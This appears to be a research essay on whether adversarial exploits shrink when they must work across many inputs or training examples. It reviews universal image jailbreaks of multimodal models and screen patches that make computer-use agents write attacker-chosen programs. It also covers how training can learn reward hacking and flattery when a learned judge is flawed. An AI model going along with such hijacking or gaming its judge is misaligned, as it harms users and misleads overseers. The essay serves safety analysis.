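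Liu and Lao took their method for making universal images from *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025), in which Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues showed such images to models directly. They fitted one image per model to 150 questions, two thirds of them harmless and the rest harmful, to make the model begin every answer with "Sure, here it is". They report that the models also did so consistently on questions outside the fitting set. One of these models was Qwen2-VL-2B, on which Liu and Lao found no verbatim delivery in 735 pairs. The two studies used different phrases and different limits on the image, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that one image can deliver a fixed phrase across many questions when the image reaches the model unaltered.

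The main results of Rahmatullaev and colleagues instead measure how often a model gives an unsafe reply to harmful questions from a separate benchmark, SafeBench. The table gives the rates in percent.

| Attack | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3.2 | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 18.5 |
| "Sure, here it is" placed at the start of the reply | 40.1 | 14.7 | 16.0 | 45.3 |
| One text suffix shared by all questions | 26.6 | 23.7 | 40.1 | 33.2 |
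| One image, one opening phrase | 20.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 43.2 |
| One image, any of several opening phrases | 93.4 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 87.3 |

In the second row, the researchers inserted the phrase themselves, so it was always present, but the model still gave an unsafe reply less than half the time. A model can write "Sure, here it is" and then add nothing harmful. The 20.5 percent for Phi-3.5 in the fourth row may therefore understate how often the image delivered its phrase.

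Fitting the image to elicit any of several phrases, instead of just one, raised the rate on every model and more than quadrupled it on Phi-3.5. This may be because an image fitted to a single phrase can succeed by making the model recite those words, while an image fitted to many has to make the model generally compliant. The single-phrase attack was also less impressive than the paper's summary implies. It did worse than the shared text suffix on Phi-3.5 and slightly worse than the inserted phrase on LLaVA-1.5.

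Rahmatullaev and colleagues began with images fitted to one question and one model. They give no success rates for these images, so their results can't show how much less reliable an image becomes when it must work on many questions. They do report that saving such an image as a file, which rounds its pixel values, could break the attack until they allowed for rounding during fitting.

### One screen or many

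That comparison does exist for computer-use agents, which are programs that take screenshots of a user's computer, pass them to a vision-language model, and carry out the commands the model writes. In *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025), the attacker controls about a seventh of the screenshot, either part of the desktop wallpaper or the picture in a social media post. A limit on how far each pixel may change keeps this region looking ordinary.

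The attacker wanted the model to write one of two harmful programs, 33 and 52 tokens long. (A token is a word or part of a word.) An attempt counted as a success only if the model's output matched the program exactly, which is a much stricter test of delivery than Liu and Lao used.

Aichberger and colleagues first fitted each patch to one screen and one user request. They then fitted patches to all combinations of 12 screens and 12 requests, and tested them on new screens and requests, 12 of each. The table shows success rates in percent, as ranges across the two programs and two patch positions. At temperature 0 the model always writes the most likely next token, and at temperature 1 it picks each token at random according to its probability.

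| Patch fitted to | Tested on | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, one request | The same screen and request | 100 | 100 |
| One screen, one request | The same screen, new requests | 57–100 | 31–66 |
| One screen, one request | New screens, the same request | 0 | 0 |
| 12 screens, 12 requests | The same screens and requests | 100 | 90–93 |
| 12 screens, 12 requests | New screens and requests | 100 | 75–90 |

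A patch fitted to one screen did not work on any other, even though the patch stayed in the same place and only the icons or posts around it changed. Single-image patches and perturbations for classifiers depended just as much on their surroundings.

At temperature 0, the shared patches succeeded every time, both on the screens used to fit them and on new ones. At temperature 1, their success rate on the screens used to fit them was 7 to 10 points lower than that of patches made for a single screen, and it dropped by up to 15 more points on new screens.

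A single wrong token spoils the whole program, so even those losses reflect small changes in the probability of each token. If every token has a probability of 99 percent, the model writes all 33 tokens of the shorter program correctly 72 percent of the time, and all 52 tokens of the longer one 59 percent of the time. The largest drop on new screens, from 90 to 75 percent for the shorter program, corresponds to a fall in the average token probability from about 99.7 to 99.1 percent.

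Finding a shared attack took more computation. The search took 600 steps for one desktop screen and 20,000 for the shared version, and each shared step had to process eight combinations of screen and request instead of one. For the social media post, the number of steps rose from 3,000 to 28,000. This is a weak protection, because an attacker only has to run the search once.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that exploits become unreliable when they must work on many inputs. The attacks are also close to an extreme exploit, because the change is hard to see, it works nearly every time, and a wallpaper pattern without legible text could hardly resemble a computer program.

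The new screens, however, were not very different from the old ones. The wallpaper or post was always the same, nothing covered the patch, and the post with the patch always came first. Brown's toaster patch, by contrast, had to work at random positions, sizes and angles. Success fell when Aichberger and colleagues tested some larger changes. Replacing the component that labels the buttons and text on the screen lowered the success rate to between 40 and 98 percent at temperature 0, depending on the program and the setting. When the agent found the website on its own and came across the patch in the middle of a task, the two programs succeeded on new screens 67 and 42 percent of the time.

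Both kinds of patch were also close to their maximum at temperature 0, so a tighter limit on pixel changes might separate them.

### New models

Making a patch work on a new model is much harder than making it work on a new screen. Aichberger and colleagues fitted one patch to three versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 at once, which took about 74,000 steps. The patch succeeded every time on all three at temperature 0, and 92 to 97 percent of the time at temperature 1. It failed on a fourth version from the same family, where it made the program slightly more likely, but not likely enough for the model to write it.

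A patch fitted to twelve screens worked on new screens, but fitting it to three models did not make it work on a new model. Part of the reason may be the number of examples. In the linear model of shared perturbations, with a cosine of 0.1 between gradients, a perturbation fitted to three images pushes a new image 25 percent of the way to its decision boundary, compared with 92 percent for a perturbation fitted to 100. Attackers can collect thousands of screenshots, but they have few models to fit a patch to, and each additional model increases the computation the search needs.

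Attacks that only need to cause an error transfer better to other models, but their success rate still drops considerably. In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) studied models that match photographs with captions. Their attack, HRA, adds one universal perturbation to every photograph, with an L-infinity bound of 12, and replaces a word in every caption with one fixed word. It succeeds if the model no longer ranks the correct match first. They fitted HRA to a version of CLIP and tested it on other models, including ALBEF. The table gives success rates in percent.

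| Attack | CLIP, finding the caption | CLIP, finding the photograph | ALBEF, finding the caption | ALBEF, finding the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation and word | 90.6 | 95.7 | 41.0 | 70.3 |
| Perturbation only | 80.5 | 89.3 | 20.3 | 21.2 |
| Word only | 36.3 | 67.9 | 22.7 | 58.0 |

(The paper also gives 99.1 percent for the first figure in the top row, in a second set of results.)

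The perturbation alone loses about three quarters of its effect on ALBEF. The combined attack keeps more of its effect, mainly because it also substitutes its own word for the most important one in the caption. If the caption says that a dog is running through a field and the attack removes "dog", even a person would have trouble finding the right photograph. Some of the attack's success therefore comes from deleting information, just as a sticker can succeed by covering the object.

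The gradient-aggregation method that did well on ImageNet classifiers fared even worse. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, its success rate against caption retrieval was 92.4 percent on CLIP but only 8.5 percent on ALBEF. HRA's perturbation also had less effect on a new task. When the BLIP model captioned perturbed photographs, its score for agreement with human captions fell only from 131 to 107.

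One result appears to contradict this. In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer questions about several images at once. They perturbed two of the images with an L-infinity bound of 12 and left the rest clean. They fitted the perturbations to one model, Mantis-CLIP, where the success rate averaged 71.9 percent over five benchmarks. On six other models it was between 71.9 and 79.9 percent, so the attack seemed no less effective on models it wasn't fitted to.

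An attack counts as successful here if the model gives a wrong answer, but the paper doesn't report how often the models are wrong on clean images. A model that chose at random among three answers would be wrong 67 percent of the time, so the models with the highest success rates may be the ones that make the most mistakes without an attack. Under the same scoring, LAMP beat the best of several other attacks by an average of 19.5 points, so its perturbations do have some effect on models they were not fitted to. We can't tell how large that effect is without the clean error rates.

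On one benchmark, LAMP's shared perturbation scored 73.4 percent, while Jailbreak-MLLM, which fits a separate perturbation to each image, scored 54.7 percent. This gap is not evidence that sharing a perturbation works better, because Jailbreak-MLLM was designed to make models comply with harmful requests, not answer questions wrongly. Attackers may still prefer a shared perturbation because it is faster to use. Ishmam and colleagues report that preparing an image takes 600 seconds with Jailbreak-MLLM and half a second with LAMP.

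These papers provide little evidence about the strongest commercial models. Liu and Lao tried one of their two verbatim successes on GPT-4o by hand. The model mentioned distortion in the picture, read the computer code correctly and did not produce the web address. A single attempt can't establish a success rate, but the result fits the pattern that attacks rarely make a different model produce the chosen content.

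### Shared words

Text is another way to test whether exploits become recognisable when they must work on many inputs, because people can read a phrase and judge whether it makes sense.

The substituted word in HRA cannot settle this question because Zhang and colleagues take it from the captions used to fit the attack, which guarantees that it is a real word. A search that can combine tokens freely is a better test. Wallace and colleagues ran one in 2019, in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looking for short phrases that would have the same effect on a language model whatever text they accompanied.

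Some of their phrases exposed regularities in the training dataset. If a word appears mostly in examples with one answer, a model can learn to give that answer whenever the word appears, and a search for a universal phrase will tend to find that word. A person who knows the dataset can work out why such a phrase works. Other phrases were gibberish, although they too had to work on many inputs.

The gibberish phrases are evidence against a general rule that exploits that work on many inputs must be meaningful to people, as Perlin noise is for images. Such an exploit has to use something the model responds to in many contexts, and whether a person can make sense of it depends on what the model has learned to respond to.

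## From shared perturbations to shared weights

Developers use gradient descent to train networks, just as attackers use it to fool them, and training also has to find one setting that works on many inputs. This suggests an argument that training should be less prone to extreme exploits than attacks on single images are:

1. An exploit that must work on many inputs is milder than one made for a single input, meaning that it is larger, less reliable or more recognisable.
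2. Training adjusts one set of weights, which must work on every example in the training set.
3. Gradient training should therefore find milder exploits than attacks on single inputs do.

In training, an exploit is a setting of the weights that earns a good score in a way the developers did not intend, for example by fooling a learned judge. The argument is a reconstruction that no one seems to have published in this form. Park and colleagues come closest to the first premise, though they write about perturbations rather than training. They treat the need for one vector to work on all inputs as the only technical difference between a universal attack and a standard one.

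The experiments only partly support the first premise. Shared perturbations have to be larger than per-image ones, but on ordinary networks they can be almost as reliable, and they need not be recognisable. Even if the premise were entirely true, the conclusion would follow only if shared weights behave like shared perturbations.

### A perturbation as a change of biases

In one respect they do. The first layer of a network multiplies the image $x$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a list of constants $b$, called biases. If an attacker adds a universal perturbation $v$ to the image, the layer computes

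$$W(x+v)+b = Wx + (b+Wv).$$

The right-hand side describes a network with slightly different biases that receives the original image. The later layers are the same in both cases, so this network gives the same output on each original image as the unmodified network gives on the perturbed version. An attacker who can only add a fixed pattern to the input therefore has some of the power of someone who can edit the network. A per-image attack isn't equivalent to a single edit of this kind, because each image would need different biases.

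The equivalence has two limits. It fails wherever adding $v$ would push a pixel value below 0 or above 255, since the image file cannot store such a value. Also, a convolutional network normally uses the same bias at every position where it applies a filter. The first layer of ResNet-50 applies 64 filters at 112 by 112 positions each, which gives 802,816 outputs. A universal perturbation can shift each output by a different amount, which changing 64 shared biases could not do. But the perturbation has only 150,528 pixel values, so the shifts cannot all be set independently, and the size bound keeps them small. The perturbation therefore amounts to a restricted change of biases in a network that has a separate bias at every position.

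A patch has no equivalent of this kind because it replaces pixels instead of adding to them. Suppose a patch sets one pixel to 120. That is a change of −80 in a photograph where the pixel was 200, and of +70 in one where it was 50. Let $m$ be 1 for the pixels that the patch covers and 0 for the others, let $p$ be the patch, and let $\odot$ mean multiplication entry by entry. The first layer then computes

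$$W\left((1-m)\odot x\right) + \left(b + W(m \odot p)\right).$$

The second term is again a change in the biases. The first term has also changed, because the weights on the covered pixels no longer have an effect. A patch in a fixed place is therefore equivalent to changing both weights and biases. If the patch can appear anywhere, no single change is equivalent to it, because each position disables different weights.

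The bias equivalence supports the argument by showing that fitting a universal perturbation is a limited kind of training, with the same averaging over images and the same cancellation between them. However, the equivalence doesn't work in reverse. If training changes the matrix by $\Delta W$, the first layer's output shifts by $\Delta W x$, which differs from image to image, so no fixed perturbation can reproduce it.

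### Adjustable numbers per image

A rough count also seems to favour the argument. A per-image attack on a 224 by 224 photograph can adjust 150,528 numbers for that one image. A universal perturbation fitted to 10,000 photographs can adjust the same 150,528 numbers, which is about 15 per image. PyTorch's documentation lists 25,557,032 adjustable parameters for ResNet-50, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, so training can adjust about 20 numbers per image. If having many adjustable numbers per image is what makes exploits extreme, training should resemble a universal attack much more than a per-image one.

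But the same number of parameters can do far more as weights than as pixel changes. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) shows that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can assign any labels to $n$ different images with $d$ pixel values each. For ImageNet, that is only about 2.1 parameters per image.

One way to build such a network starts by turning each image into a single number $z$, using $d$ weights chosen so that no two images get the same number. It then adds one neuron per image, with its own threshold $t_j$ and output weight $w_j$:

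$$N(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(0,\; z - t_j).$$

Suppose three images have $z$ equal to 1, 2 and 3, the outputs should be +1, −1 and +1, and the thresholds are just below the $z$ values, at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Only the first neuron is active on the first image, so $w_1 = 2$ gives the right output for that image. The second neuron is inactive on the first image, so setting $w_2 = -8$ corrects the output for the second image without changing the output for the first. Setting $w_3 = 16$ then corrects the output for the third. The same procedure works for a million images with random labels.

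A pixel change in a universal perturbation has no such threshold. It affects every image in the base set, so a correction for one image can make the perturbation fail on another. The count of numbers per image does not reflect this difference.

### Weights that act differently on each image

The difference also appears in the gradients. Let $e_i$ be the gradient of the loss on image $x_i$ with respect to the first layer's outputs. The gradient for the biases is $e_i$, the gradient for a universal perturbation is $W^\top e_i$, and the gradient for the weights is $e_i x_i^\top$, which contains the image itself.

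Suppose a neuron receives two images with two pixels each, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The loss on A would fall if the neuron's output rose, and the loss on B would fall by the same amount if the output dropped. These opposite effects cancel in the average gradient for the bias and for any shared perturbation. They don't cancel for the weights, because raising the first weight and lowering the second reduces the loss on both images.

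In general, the cosine between two images' gradients for these weights is the cosine between $e_i$ and $e_j$ multiplied by the cosine between the images themselves. If $e_i$ and $e_j$ point in exactly opposite directions, no shared perturbation can work on both images in the linear model. But if the images are perpendicular, the cosine for the weights is zero, and a shared weight change needs to be only $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as a change for one image. Real photographs are seldom perpendicular, but a cosine of 0.2 between them would raise the factor only to about 1.6. The multiplication also weakens agreement between gradients, so weight changes that work on many images have less of an advantage over changes that work on only a few.

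A fixed perturbation $v$ can also have different effects on different images, because the later layers are nonlinear. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) used this to search for a single perturbation that would give every image in a batch its own target label, chosen at random from the 1,000 ImageNet labels. On a ResNet-50 with 224 by 224 inputs, 200 gradient steps were enough to succeed on every image in batches of up to about 160.

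This works because each image has different surroundings in the space of possible images, so one shared step can take one photograph into the region for "laptop" and another into the region for "turtle". If each region has a random label, the chance that one step gives all 160 images the right labels is 1 in $1000^{160}$, or 1 in $10^{480}$. Fort concludes that each image must have an enormous number of such regions nearby, or the search would find nothing.

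So a universal perturbation can treat images differently, but in these cases it took a perturbation that was large by the usual standards and had about 940 adjustable numbers per image, compared with 15 for one fitted to 10,000 photographs. These perturbations also only had to work on the images in the batch.

### Memorising random labels

Weights can do the same for whole datasets. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the label on each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with a random one. A network could then get the labels right only by learning something specific to each image. The table gives accuracy in percent for networks trained without the usual safeguards against memorising.

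| Network | Parameters per image | Training images, random labels | Test images, random labels | Test images, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 33 | 100.0 | 9.8 | 85.8 |
| Small AlexNet | 28 | 99.8 | 9.9 | 76.1 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 35 | 100.0 | 10.5 | 52.4 |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 24 | 99.3 | 10.6 | 50.5 |

The networks learned almost all the random labels, with the same training settings as before and only a modest increase in training time. On ImageNet, Inception V3 learned 95.2 percent of a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes. One set of weights can therefore produce a separate, arbitrary response to nearly every image, which is direct evidence against inferring that exploits will be mild because the weights are shared.

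The same networks did well on new images when the labels were true, so the result does not show that training usually works this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, stresses that the experiment rules out only explanations based on the network's design alone. A better explanation must also include something else, such as the structure of the data or the training method's tendency to reach certain solutions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes a similar point about capacity. If these networks could represent only simple functions, they would have made many training errors on random labels, but they made almost none.

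This changes the reason for expecting mild exploits. The weights have room for quirks of individual images, so if training avoids them, it must be because shared patterns are easier to learn when there are any. The experiments with partly random labels suggest that training does prefer shared patterns, but that this doesn't stop networks from learning the quirks too. The networks learned the remaining pattern and also memorised the wrong labels, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of wrong labels.

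If a learned judge makes a few isolated mistakes on the training examples, a network could learn to exploit each one separately. It would need to see the examples repeatedly, since the networks in the experiment began to fit the random labels only after several passes through the data. The memorised responses would not help it on new inputs. An exploit that carries over to new inputs has to use something that many inputs have in common, so that part of the original argument still holds.

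Memorising may also make a network easier to attack. Fort trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 once with real labels and once with random ones. One perturbation could control more images at once on the network trained with random labels, and the perturbation could be smaller.

### Training without a small size bound

An attacker keeps a perturbation small so that nobody will notice it, but developers don't care how far the weights move in training, as long as the network performs well. In the three-image example above, the output weights went from 2 to −8 to 16, and nothing in training prevents such growth.

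In the linear model, a perturbation for 10,000 images with perpendicular gradients must be 100 times as long as one for a single image, which would make most perturbations conspicuous. For a change to the weights, the same factor is no obstacle if nothing penalizes length. So the first of the three claims, that shared exploits are larger, is little reassurance about weights, even if it is true of them.

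Weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls the weights towards zero, is the nearest thing to a size bound. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues describe it as equivalent to confining the weights to a ball whose radius depends on the strength of the pull. With weight decay, the small Inception and the simpler networks still fitted the random labels of CIFAR-10 perfectly, but AlexNet failed to learn them. Limiting the size of the weights can therefore prevent memorising in some networks, but the usual settings don't reliably do so.

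PAC-Bayes theory offers a more refined measure than length. It compares a probability distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data, $P$, with the distribution after training, $Q$. The theory guarantees low error on new inputs if $Q$ fits the training data and stays close to $P$, where $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures the distance. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that learning may adapt to the data, but the guarantee weakens as it adapts more. Learning fifty thousand separate quirks should move $Q$ much further from $P$ than learning one common pattern. This weakens the guarantee but does not stop training from finding the quirks.

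### Shared patterns that help

In 2018, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein used a universal perturbation without a small size bound to give an image classifier a new task without changing its weights, a method they called adversarial reprogramming. They placed each small picture, such as a handwritten digit, in the middle of the same large frame of pixels and fed the whole image to an ImageNet classifier. They fitted the frame by gradient steps so that each of ten ImageNet labels would stand for one digit, and the classifier then correctly classified digits that had not been used in the fitting.

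Adding such a frame is equivalent to changing the biases. If $x$ is the small picture surrounded by zeros and $v$ is the frame, the network receives $x+v$, and the equation for the first layer applies exactly. Later work on visual prompting uses the same technique for non-adversarial purposes, adapting a large model to a task by adding a learned pattern to every image.

These cases lie between universal attacks and training. The adjustable numbers are pixel values, as in an attack, but the goal is good performance on a dataset, and there is no limit on how conspicuous the pattern can be. One shared pattern makes a network give ten different answers to ten kinds of digit, so its effect is neither weak nor limited to a single response. Much of the weakness of ordinary universal perturbations must therefore come from the limit on their size, and sharing alone is less restrictive than those perturbations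 suggest. The frame still relies on features that the classifier has already learned, so it does not show what shared inputs could achieve without them.

### Flaws that averaging keeps

Averaging over many examples removes what is specific to each and keeps what they have in common, which is reassuring only if the common part is what the developers want.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that human graders make random errors of typical size 1 when they score a model's answers, and also score every long answer 0.1 too high. On a single answer, this bias is a tenth of the random error and hardly noticeable. Averaged over 10,000 answers, the random error shrinks to about 0.01 but the bias is still 0.1, ten times as large. Training on more data therefore makes the bias easier to detect, and the model learns to write long answers.

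Universal perturbations are examples of this, since the pattern that remains after averaging can still fool VGG-16 on 98 percent of images. The network had a weakness common to nearly all images, and averaging was a good way to find it. If a learned judge had such a weakness, averaging over training examples would not protect the judge and could make the weakness easier to find.

The first and third claims about sharing help in judging how serious such a flaw would be. A flaw common to most inputs should show up in an ordinary sample of outputs, so developers who read a few hundred answers could notice that they had all become longer. They would miss a flaw that affects one input in a billion. But people will recognize the longer answers as a flaw only if they don't share the preference for length, and graders who do may see only improvement in the same sample.

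Disagreements about AI risk sometimes depend on this point. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that gradient descent has fine control over every parameter of a network, which makes the result predictable from the training data. They summarise their view as "You do get what you train for." They also say that existing systems make risks like flattery of users and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task) plausible. Both observations fit the account of systematic flaws. If the training signal favours flattery across many conversations, close control over the parameters makes flattery more likely.

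### Whether anything in training looks for flaws

Some researchers who are optimistic about alignment make an argument closely related to the one from sharing, but without appealing to averaging. They argue that training, unlike security, has no intelligent opponent. A filter that stops 99 percent of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers study it and change their methods. A training method that produces good behaviour 99 percent of the time doesn't get worse in this way, because gradient descent doesn't search for the remaining 1 percent. On this view, the inputs that break today's chatbots provide little evidence about training, because they come from users who are trying to break the chatbots.

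Barnett and colleagues apply similar reasoning to more capable systems. They see no reason to expect future AIs to operate in environments that select inputs adversarially, so strange behaviour on such inputs is weak evidence of how those AIs would normally act.

Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, accepts part of this. In a 2018 comment quoted in Zack M. Davis's essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, he grants that one can treat gradient descent as neutral. His concern is that the functions it learns contain what he calls squiggles, which are errors on special inputs that a powerful intelligence could later find.

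One reply to the optimists is that a search need not be hostile to find flaws. When developers train a system to please a learned judge, the system's outputs are the judge's inputs. Let $J(x,y)$ be the judge's score for answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $\pi_\theta(x)$ be the answer from a system with weights $\theta$. Training looks for

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[J(x, \pi_\theta(x))\right].$$

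The same weights produce different answers to different questions, so a large enough network could in principle learn a different way of fooling the judge for each kind of question. No one has to intend this, since the procedure favours any answer with a higher score, whether or not it deserves one.

How likely training is to find such answers depends on how it searches. If gradients pass from the judge back into the system, each step points directly towards a higher score. Reinforcement learning often relies on sampling instead. The system produces answers, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so it can reinforce an exploit only after the system has produced it. If an exploit turns up once in $10^{12}$ answers and training samples $10^9$, the chance that it ever appears is about one in a thousand. Training therefore finds common flaws easily and very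 rare ones hardly at all. The argument from sharing leads to roughly the same conclusion, but for a different reason.

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis warns about a stronger search. Suppose a function tells an AI system whether an action looks good, and is right almost all the time on natural inputs. Davis argues that the function is still unsafe if developers use it to drive an enormous search for highly optimised actions, because it may behave very differently on those. For example, a system might generate 10,000 candidate plans for one task and carry out the one that the function rates highest. A flaw that affects one plan in 10,000 has a 63 percent chance of appearing among the candidates, and if the flaw gives a plan the top score, the system will choose that plan whenever the flaw appears.

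Such a search starts afresh for every task. The chosen plan has to score well only once, just as a per-image perturbation has to fool a model on only one image, so the second premise of the argument from sharing does not apply. The optimists' claim and Davis's warning are largely compatible, because the claim is about what training does to a system's weights and the warning is about what a system or its developers do with a judge afterwards.

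Davis also cites an experiment showing that a strong search can find errors after ordinary testing has found none. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million random ones. Yet its boundary was an ellipsoid with most of its axes the wrong length, so it misclassified some points on the spheres. Random sampling puts the error rate below about 3 in 10 million, which would be reassuring for a system that received only random points, but someone who can follow the gradient could still find the errors.

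The strength of the search depends on the searching system's computing power and what it knows about the judge. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* distinguishes a system that can only run its own network from one with a large computing cluster. It also distinguishes a system with a general idea of how the judge works from one that can query the judge or read its weights. The essay warns against relying on secrecy to limit what a system knows about the judge.

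The first of two main replies to Davis's warning is that a judge only has to be right about the answers the current system is likely to give, not every possible answer. If people keep correcting the judge as the system changes, each round of corrections allows a little more optimisation before the judge's errors matter. This approach suits gradual training better than a single huge search, which may go far beyond the answers anyone has checked.

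The second reply is that better training can remove the squiggles. In the exchange that Davis quotes, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that a classifier needs a larger network and more data to get every small variation of an image right than to get most of them right, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. Davis thinks later evidence somewhat favours this view. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo trained classifiers to withstand perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 10, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and then attacked them with perturbations of up to 30. For comparison, two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. The perturbations that changed the classifiers' answers also changed the answers of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random perturbations of norm 30 did not affect people's answers.

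Each of those perturbations was made for one image, so they became recognisable because of how the classifier was trained, not because they had to work on many images. For anyone who wants exploits of a judge to be large and visible, training the judge in a similar way may be more dependable than hoping that shared weights will have the same effect.

Adversarial training is harder to apply to a judge of plans than to a classifier of photographs. It needs a set of changes that should not affect the correct answer. For photographs, changes with a small L2 norm serve that purpose fairly well, but a small edit can turn a good plan into a disastrous one. Developers would have to ask people for the correct rating of each new plan that the search finds, which is slow and expensive, and people can also be fooled.
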